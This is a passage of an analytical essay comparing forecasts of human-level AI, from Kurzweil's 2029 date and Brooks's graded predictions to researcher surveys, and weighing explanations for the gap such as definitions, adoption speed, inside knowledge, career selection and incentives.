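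Rodney Brooks, a member of that panel, has made predictions that could more easily be proved wrong than the panel's. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he grades them in public every January. Most are that something will not happen before a given year. He was right that driverless cars would spread far more slowly than their makers promised. He also expected a widely recognised "next big thing" after deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts the new chatbots as fulfilling that prediction, which is a generous grade because they run on deep learning.

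At least one of Brooks's dates was too late. He wrote that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would come no earlier than 2032, even in a restricted part of a major American city. Waymo was selling such rides to the public in San Francisco by 2024. Brooks correctly points out that remote staff help the cars when they get stuck, but passengers got the service he described. He predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would come no earlier than 2048.

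Predictions of the form "not before 2048" look correct every year unless the event happens before then. Brooks's record on them will stay almost perfect for decades if he is right, but it would look the same today if the robot he describes were going to arrive in 2028.

### Singularist dates that have expired

Kurzweil has made far more checkable predictions than any other singularist. He reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 86% of them entirely or essentially correct. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports how volunteers assessed predictions for the same year from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Only about 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". For example, he had wrongly expected people to create most text by dictation by 2009. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's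 2019 predictions, volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false.

An accuracy of 42% is not bad for detailed claims made ten years ahead, many of which would have sounded odd in 1999. The drop in accuracy between Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and those for 2019 matters more for the dates most people care about. He was usually right that a technology would exist and wrong about how soon most people would use it. Such errors weaken his 2029 forecast less, because it is about what a machine can do.

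His bet with Mitchell Kapor will test that forecast. Each man staked $10,000 for charity. Three judges will each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer wins if at least two judges believe it is human and the judges rank it as at least as human as two of the three people. As of December 2026, the bet was still open, with three years to run.

Machines have already passed shorter versions of the test. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a computer would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, San Diego reported that GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, passed for human in 73% of five-minute conversations. Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late. This result doesn't settle the bet in Kurzweil's favour, because a two-hour test is much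 harder when a determined judge can return to earlier answers and look for contradictions.

The company heads' shortest-term predictions have mostly failed. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger marks both predictions as missed. Amodei's date was precise enough that the miss is clear. The verdict on Musk depends on reading "smarter" in its ordinary sense, though an AI that could not yet do most office jobs hardly met that standard. The site also marks down Sam Altman for writing that AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025, which is a harsher verdict because he wrote "may".

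These failures are weaker evidence about singularists in general than they appear to be. Only predictions dated 2026 or earlier could have expired by 2026, so the expired dates are the earliest ones anybody gave. If HLMI arrives in 2029, Musk's prediction of 2025 and Simon's of 1985 will still have been wrong, but Kurzweil's will be exactly right. Counting the failures so far can't show whether HLMI will arrive in 2029 or 2090.

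### From narrow tasks to human-level AI

Nor can the surveys' errors on narrow tasks be turned directly into a new date for HLMI. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it arrives only with the last one. If T₁, T₂, … are the years in which AI masters each task, then

T(HLMI) = max(T₁, T₂, …).

In the 2023 survey, the 50% year was 2040 for wiring a house and 2050 for solving a famous mathematical problem. If these dates were certain, machines would first be able to do both tasks in 2050. If they could do the mathematics in 2026 instead, the date for both would move to 2040, and further progress in mathematics would not bring it any closer. The 24-year error on one task would therefore move the combined date by ten years, and would not move it at all if wiring were the later task.

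Respondents also got the order of the tasks wrong. They expected HLMI to arrive before AI solved a famous mathematical problem, yet AI has now helped to solve one and still cannot wire a house. People had treated research mathematics as one of the last abilities that machines would match, probably because so few people can do it. Folding laundry looked easy in 2016 but proved hard. A task's difficulty for humans was a poor guide to its difficulty for machines, and it may be equally poor for the tasks that remain.

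Early successes are still relevant to the later ones. If the methods that worked in mathematics also work for robots, or if AI speeds up robotics research, all the remaining dates should move earlier. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's study of Anthropic found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop AI research from accelerating further, which is a reason to expect some of the speed to carry over. But robotics may still progress more slowly, because a robot learning to wire houses has to handle real cable and have someone check its work, while an AI can try a proof thousands of times in an afternoon and learn at once whether it worked.

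## How large the gap is and what explains it

In most surveys since 2011, AI researchers have given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by a date roughly 20 to 30 years after 2029, the year Ray Kurzweil predicted. Much of that gap comes from comparing one confident date with a range of probabilities, since the researchers always gave 2029 some chance. A real disagreement remains, and differences in definition explain only part of it. There is little evidence for the other popular explanations, such as inside knowledge, career choice and money.

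The table compares forecasts made from 2005 to 2013, in 2016, and from 2023 to 2026.

| Source | Date made | Thing predicted | Probability and year | Chance by 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2005, repeated in 2024 | AI that passes a long Turing test | 2029, no probability | At least 50%, judging by his bet |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2011 | AI that can replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 10% by 2028, 50% by 2050 | 12% |
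| Müller and Bostrom, most cited authors | 2012–13 | AI that can do most professions as well as a typical person | 10% by 2024, 50% by 2050 | 18% |
| First AI100 panel | 2016 | AI that replaces all human jobs | "Highly unlikely" within a generation | Not given |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | HLMI | 10% by 2025, 50% by 2061 | 14% |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | HLMI | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | 14% |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | FAOL | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | 4% |
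| Hassabis | July 2025 | AGI | 50% by 2030 | Under 50% |
| Kokotajlo | January 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task | 50% by December 2030 | Under 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI that beats strong professionals at non-physical work | 20% by 2039, 50% by about 2057 | 5% |
| *AI 2027* authors | November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 | At least 35% to 65% |

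Most of the survey figures in the last column are read off a straight line between the 10% and 50% years. The 4% and 5% figures are rougher estimates, calculated as if the chance rose steadily from zero in the year of the survey.

Around 2012, the researchers' 50% year was 21 years after Kurzweil's date. The gap grew to 32 years in 2016 and shrank to 18 years in 2023. In the first half of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's 50% year and that of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts were about 26 years apart. The gap has therefore not closed steadily, even though both sides have moved their dates.

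### Reading 2029 and 2045 off the researchers' curves

By 2029 a straight line between the 10% and 50% years of the 2023 HLMI forecast has reached

10% + 40% × (2029 − 2027) / (2047 − 2027) = 14%.

Published researchers, taken together, thus gave Kurzweil's date about one chance in seven.

The 2016 respondents also gave it 14%, which makes opinion look unchanged. But seven years had passed in which HLMI could have arrived and did not. On the 2016 curve, about 8 of those 14 percentage points belonged to the years before 2023. Someone who kept to that curve, and knew in 2023 that HLMI had not arrived, would have given 2029 a chance of only

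(14.4 − 7.8) / (100 − 7.8) ≈ 7%.

By this rough measure, Kurzweil's date came to look twice as likely between the two surveys.

Kurzweil's probability has to be inferred from his bet on 2029. The bet was at even stakes, so if he made it sincerely, he thought the probability was at least 50%. The remaining disagreement is therefore between 14% and 50% or more. To move from 14% to 50%, a researcher would need evidence about six times as likely to appear if HLMI is coming by 2029 as if it is not. That difference is large, but much smaller than the difference between "soon" and "never".

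The 18-year difference between 2029 and 2047 also overstates the gap a little. Kurzweil's date is only about 11 years earlier than the date from respondents who, like him, gave years instead of probabilities.

The disagreement is wider over 2045, when Kurzweil expects the singularity. On the 2023 curve, HLMI has a 46% chance of arriving by then. But the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at every profession would follow within two years of HLMI, and 60% within thirty. Multiplying the probability that HLMI arrives in each year by the chance that far better machines follow before 2045, then adding the results, gives a total of about 12%. This figure is rough because it combines an average curve with median answers, and it probably overstates the chance of Kurzweil's singularity, which involves much more than machines that outclass professionals.

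### Different machines

Differing definitions do not explain the whole gap, because it persists in the two cases where the groups forecast the most similar machines.

Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 5% chance that by then a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test and meet three other requirements. The extra requirements make this harder than Kurzweil's bet, but fooling a determined judge for two hours was probably the hardest of the four, so the other three probably don't explain most of the gap between 5% and 50%. Few specialists took part, and they answered just before ChatGPT appeared.

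In the other case, from 2026, Kokotajlo expected AGI about 26 years sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast, even though his AGI must beat top experts and the institute's need only beat strong professionals. The institute's conditions on price and on agreement among its panel might account for several of those years, but probably not all 26.

Definitions matter more in other comparisons. Metaculus users expect a "weakly general" system about three years before a general one, so a reader who confused the two questions would mistake that gap for a disagreement. Sarma and colleagues conclude from a literature review that definitions explain only some of the disagreement. They point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

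### Building it and using it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for slow change in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and say that to view AI as normal "is not to understate its impact" (quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

They separate inventing a technology from putting it to use. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, illustrates the stages with lawyers. A new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Diffusion is slow because individuals have to learn what the tool is good for, and then organisations, and sometimes laws, have to change. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, although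 everyone involved knows the drawbacks of the delay. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not expect progress to stall. They think the effects will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so a disappointing model or a breakthrough should not change anyone's mind about their argument. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much like 2025.

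The evidence on adoption is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI coding assistants became widespread among programmers within one to four years of release, whereas medical systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, training and integration. Anthropic (2025) reported that 40% of American employees used AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier, and that the internet took about five years to spread as far. Anthropic sells AI, and its figure counts anyone who uses AI at all, which is a much weaker condition than a firm reorganising its work around AI. Sarma and colleagues report that Danish data showed hardly any effect of AI on the labour market up to early 2024.

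Kokotajlo's record supports the distinction. In 2021 he published an essay predicting what would happen up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo has conceded the second point.

Even so, slow adoption cannot explain much of the gap in the table, because the AI Impacts surveys told respondents to ignore adoption, and the other surveys in the table asked when machines would exist or what they could do.

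Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the singularists about what machines can do, as well as about adoption. They consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because they think such teams already extract nearly all the available information. They also wrote in their guide that AI was nowhere near improving itself. That claim has held up poorly, now that METR has estimated that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research. Their broader point still holds, because a company that designs better models faster still has to wait for hospitals, courts and regulators.

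### Trends against experience

Singularists usually start from a measured trend, and academics from their experience of how research goes. This difference does not seem to explain the gap. If it did, formal models would give earlier dates than people's judgement does, but Grace and colleagues list the results of a January 2023 review in which the models gave later dates.

| Kind of forecast | 50% years |
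|---|---|
| Formal models | 2052, 2064, after 2100 (two models), after 3000 |
| People's judgement | 2039, 2040, 2043, 2060 |

Ajeya Cotra's model, which gave 2052 as its 50% year, compares the computing power available for training AI with estimates of what a brain uses. Sarma and colleagues report that later analysts put updated trends into models of this kind and got dates around 2030. The method stayed much the same, but the date moved about two decades earlier. So the important difference is between forecasters who extrapolate the last few years and those who give more weight to earlier ones.

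Early in 2026 Sarma and colleagues worked out both versions for METR's time horizon. AI agents would manage week-long projects in the late 2020s if the horizon kept doubling at its long-run pace, or in late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration lasted. With METR's November figures of 27 hours and a 3.6-month doubling time, a 40-hour week is

3.6 × log₂(40 / 27) ≈ 2 months

away, which matches the faster version. People who trusted the recent trend have done better on this measure so far. That does not settle the question for HLMI, for which nobody has a trend line that ends at a known point.

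Experience can also make researchers too skeptical. Those who remember decades of failed promises have good reason to doubt the next one, but those promises relied on methods that stopped improving, so their failure is weaker evidence about a method that has kept improving.

### What company staff know

AI companies use their models before anyone else does. OpenAI spent six months on safety work and other preparation before it released GPT-4, as Field and colleagues note, so its staff were at least half a year ahead of the public. The surveys give a way to estimate what such a lead is worth. If opinion always moved as fast as it did between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, by 13 years in 14 months, people with six months' advance notice would give dates about

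13 × 6 / 14 ≈ 5.6 years

earlier than everyone else. Opinion seldom moves that fast, so the true figure is probably smaller. Even the full 5.6 years would cover only half of the 11-year gap.

Inside information clearly has some effect on forecasts. In the autumn of 2026, METR's report on Anthropic helped persuade Eli Lifland, who works outside the companies, to move his dates years earlier. But first-hand impressions are less reliable than data. Sarma and colleagues describe a trial of early-2025 tools in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since, but the trial is a good reason to discount impressions of a speedup until someone has measured it. The companies hold most of the relevant records and publish few of them.

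People can also predict an early date without having access. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, and he and his colleagues have given earlier dates than most people who still work at such companies.

### Who chooses to work there

People who expect AGI soon have more reason than others to join a company trying to build it, as some of the interviewed researchers suggested. If so, company staff would give earlier dates even if they learned nothing from the work. For example, in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo already gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2029.

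One example and some impressions are not enough to measure the gap. The right test would record people's forecasts before and after they changed jobs, but no published study seems to have done this. The 2023 AI Impacts survey recorded whether respondents worked in industry or academia, but Grace and colleagues do not report the two groups' forecast dates separately. They do report the groups' opinions about the outcome of HLMI, which were similar. The median industry respondent gave a 12.75% chance of an extremely good outcome and the median academic gave 10%, while both gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad one.

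This suggests that working in industry alone makes little difference. But "industry" includes people who build fraud detectors for banks, and frontier companies employ a small minority of the field. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could at least compare the dates given by the two broad groups.

### Money and reputation

Company heads benefit from predicting that AGI will arrive soon. Investors pay more for a share in a company that is about to build AGI than in one that may build it in 2060, and talented engineers would rather work for the first company. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, whereas Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade.

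Sarma and colleagues give two reasons for caution about treating this spending as independent evidence that AGI is near, even though the companies are risking their own money. The companies that spend the most also tend to announce the earliest dates, so the forecasts and the investments support each other. A company may also invest without believing in an early date, because it could not survive a rival building AGI first.

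Nobody has shown, however, that company heads say one thing in public and believe another, and some facts count against it. Demis Hassabis's estimate of an even chance by 2030 is close to that of Metaculus users, who have no shares to sell. Most of the company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed also thought the route to automated AI research was clear, though they spoke anonymously and so could not impress investors. They may own shares, which could make them hopeful, but they had little reason to mislead the interviewer. The heads of several leading companies also called for slower progress in September 2026. That could put investors off, although warning people how powerful a product will be also advertises it.

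A prediction that AGI will arrive soon can have effects whether or not the speaker believes it. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that chips would keep improving at a steady rate. He later called this "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chipmaker planned to keep up with it. Predictions of early AGI may likewise bring it closer if they attract money and engineers.

Academics have the opposite incentive. Governments and companies cut funding for AI sharply in the mid-1970s and again around 1990, both times after researchers had promised too much. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build general intelligence in the 1990s, told Musser that anyone who talked about real thinking machines then was considered "a nutcase". A professor told Field and colleagues that scepticism is part of academic culture, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A company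 researcher, speaking as an outsider to academia, told them that academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding.

If academics were hiding early dates to protect their reputations, they would make bolder predictions in anonymous surveys than in reports they sign. Predictions from 2016 fit this pattern. The AI100 panel wrote in a signed report that superhuman robots were probably not possible, while researchers surveyed anonymously gave a 14% chance that machines would be better than people at every task by 2029. This is weak evidence at best, because different people answered and a panel has to agree on its wording. Asking the same academics twice, once anonymously and once for publication, would be a fair test.

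Fear of ridicule also cannot explain the survey dates, because the 2023 respondents knew their answers would be anonymous and still gave 2047. Years in a sceptical profession may have shaped their beliefs, but that would not mean they were hiding them.

### A divide that no longer follows institutions

In 2005, a reader could guess someone's view of human-level AI fairly well from their job, but such guesses are now often wrong. At that time, professors who studied machine learning mostly avoided the subject, and the people predicting arrival dates were inventors, novelists and a few roboticists.

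Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, two of the most respected academics in the field, gave short timelines in 2023. Peter Norvig, who is at Stanford after many years at Google, said that year that AGI was already here.

Some of the best-known doubters have worked in industry. Francesca Rossi, who led the 2025 AAAI panel, works at IBM. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist in October 2024 when he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and possibly much longer. He thinks language models cannot reach that level because they have no internal model of how the world works. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said a year later that AGI was about a decade away.

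These timelines are long only by the standards of the AI companies. A decade from LeCun's statement is 2034, and a decade from Karpathy's is 2035. Both are well before 2047, the date published researchers gave in 2023. In 2016, a ten-year forecast would have counted as optimistic.

Where people live and trained may now matter as much as who employs them. The only difference in dates between groups that Grace and colleagues single out is that respondents educated in Asia gave earlier forecasts. Field and colleagues interviewed researchers in Germany and Britain who were sceptical of an intelligence explosion, and one PhD student contrasted their outlook with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". Most of the leading American AI companies are based in or near Silicon Valley, so some of the apparent difference between companies and universities may be a difference between that region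 and everywhere else. There are too few interviews to separate the two explanations.
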